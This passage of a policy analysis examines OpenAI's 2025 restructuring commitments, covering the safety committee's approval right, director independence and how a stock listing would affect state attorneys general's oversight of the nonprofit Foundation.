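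California would have good grounds to object. Paragraph 9 requires an "effective approval right", consistent with practice before the Recapitalization, so an amendment that gave the committee much less would breach it. The earlier practice would be hard to prove, so both offices could ask now for the committee's 2025 minutes and a written account of which decisions it had reviewed.

The memorandum also leaves "safety and security" undefined. Under paragraph 8, the phrase includes all actions and decisions that the committee's members take in that role, so anything the committee takes up is covered. But OpenAI could argue that a decision fell outside the rule because nobody had sent it to the committee. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule in 2025 for not explicitly covering lobbying. Staff might also disagree about whether it covers a military contract or the amount of computing power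 set aside for safety research.

If the state learned of such a decision, it could ask the San Francisco court to interpret the phrase. Judges look at a word's ordinary meaning and often at how both sides have behaved since signing, so several years of silence from the attorneys general could help OpenAI defend a narrow reading. The two offices could reduce that risk by sending OpenAI a letter explaining what they think the phrase covers. If North Carolina had done something similar with "discontinue" before the Mission Health sale, it might have avoided much of its dispute with HCA.

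### Independence and headquarters

In *Our structure*, OpenAI described every Foundation director except Altman as independent when the restructuring closed. A stock exchange listing would add an outside standard for judging independence, but its strictness would depend on the exchange.

Bret Taylor, whose company Sierra builds on OpenAI's models, could pass Nasdaq's test of director independence but fail the New York Stock Exchange's. In New York, a director generally is not independent if he works for a business whose payments to the listed company exceed the greater of $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue. Nasdaq's limit is 5% of the recipient's revenue, which in this case is OpenAI's. Based on OpenAI's 2025 revenue, Sierra could pay it about $650 million a year before Taylor failed Nasdaq's test, but he could fail New York's with a far smaller sum.

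Both exchanges also exempt controlled companies from the requirement that a majority of directors be independent, and OpenAI would probably qualify because the Foundation alone appoints its board. The exemption would not cancel the promise in paragraph 15. If a director failed an exchange's independence test, a state could use that as evidence that the company's board had been too generous in judging the director independent.

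The headquarters promise could weaken for a different reason. It is subject to the company directors' duties, which include weighing stockholders' interests on matters other than safety. With public shareholders, the directors could more easily argue that lower taxes or costs elsewhere justified a move. California could object, but a judge would probably defer to directors who had considered the move honestly. The memorandum does not define "headquarters", so OpenAI could also move most of its executives elsewhere while keeping its official address in San Francisco.

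### What public shareholders would change

A listing would give the attorneys general much better documents. Under federal securities law, a company is liable to investors for a materially false statement in its offering documents, even if the mistake was honest. Its directors and bankers can be liable too, unless they checked the facts with reasonable care. The description of the Foundation's rights in OpenAI's offering documents would therefore probably be the most carefully checked so far.

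Companies generally also have to file any important contracts they have with major shareholders. OpenAI would probably have to publish the safety committee's contract and the agreement on free support for the Foundation. It would probably have to describe the Foundation's warrant too, because the warrant could dilute new investors. A clear prospectus would also help the state later, because investors who bought shares after reading that a committee could halt a release would have little reason to complain if it did.

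But the directors would feel more pressure. When reports of a delayed listing appeared in June, shares in SoftBank, a major OpenAI investor, fell by as much as 13%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to hold out for $1tn*. After a listing, news of a postponed model could lower OpenAI's own share price within minutes, and employees who held its stock would see the loss. The Foundation would lose money too, but the safety committee is not allowed to consider that loss, because the mission-only rule excludes stockholders' financial interests and the Foundation is a stockholder.

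Altman defended OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure" in his September interview. He told Fortune that the company needed to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", Ma reported. The need for such decisions is a good argument for the Foundation's control. Altman raised it while explaining why OpenAI should not list yet, so he may expect these decisions to become harder once the company has public investors.

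The new shareholders' votes would matter less than the share price. If the offering created new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, the Foundation's stake would fall from 22.3% to about 20%. Removing a director would then take about 83% of the shares the Foundation does not own, down from 86%. That would be harder to reach because small shareholders often do not vote. The Foundation would also still appoint the replacement.

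A listing would also add small investors to the people who would bear the cost if a court later gave the Foundation more shares.

### Proposals to strengthen the terms first

In May, EyesOnOpenAI requested an independent valuation before the offering, so that Bonta could first correct any shortfall in the Foundation's share. The market price would show what the company was worth, but not whether 26% had been a fair share for the Foundation in 2025. At a valuation of $1 trillion, each percentage point of the company would be worth $10 billion.

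The coalition is right about the timing, but its case that the Foundation received too little is weaker. Jennings had her own financial adviser in 2025, and the coalition's announcement did not name a specific asset that the earlier valuation had missed. A new valuation might confirm the original figure, though that would remove a doubt for investors.

Not For Private Gain has asked for less. It wants confirmation that the Foundation's and the committee's rights will survive, and it wants the Foundation to publish any approval it gives for the offering under paragraph 7. If OpenAI does not plan to change those rights, both requests would place almost no burden on it.

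The states could also ask for an independent monitor. A monitor with access to the committee's papers and meetings might notice that OpenAI had stopped sending the committee certain decisions, which neither attorney general's office would otherwise learn. The monitor's terms would need to guarantee that access and require the monitor to report directly to both attorneys general.

A court order would be stronger, and a settlement could produce one. The California Attorney General's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is already before the San Francisco court, and settling it could turn some of the 2025 commitments into a consent decree. The most valuable addition would probably be a promise not to give up the Class N shares without the attorney general's written consent. This would give California a veto like the one it has over nonprofit hospital sales.

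The states have more leverage before the offering than they will afterward, because OpenAI and its bankers will want to avoid a public dispute with its regulators. The states had even more leverage in 2025, because OpenAI had not yet shown that it could raise huge sums privately.

### The case against reopening the deal

Supporters think the 2025 terms already strike a sensible balance. Senator Chris Coons's office, in *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), praised the deal for keeping a nonprofit in control while giving the company "the flexibility it needs to compete". Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told LAist that OpenAI's nonprofit form had made it difficult to raise capital and pay employees in stock. Reopening the deal could bring back some uncertainty about both.

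OpenAI can also argue that it already made 20 concessions in exchange for the states' non-objection, and that investors relied on the result. If attorneys general demanded more whenever a company needed money, other charities might see little point in negotiating with them. A dispute that lowered the offering price would also hurt the Foundation. A 5% reduction at a $1 trillion valuation would cost it $11 billion, as in the earlier example.

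New negotiations could also go badly for the public. OpenAI might ask for something in return, such as a looser headquarters promise, and a less interested attorney general might agree. It may also be reasonable to let the Foundation give up control one day. Its board could become incompetent or corrupt, or OpenAI could lose its lead in AI, so that the Foundation could do more good with the money than with control.

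These are good reasons not to renegotiate the Foundation's 26% stake without new evidence. They are less persuasive against requiring outside consent before the Foundation gives up control, since the Foundation could still give it up if it had a sound reason. They hardly apply to a request for written confirmation that the existing rights will survive the offering. Both offices could make that request at their next quarterly meeting with OpenAI, without suing or amending the agreements.
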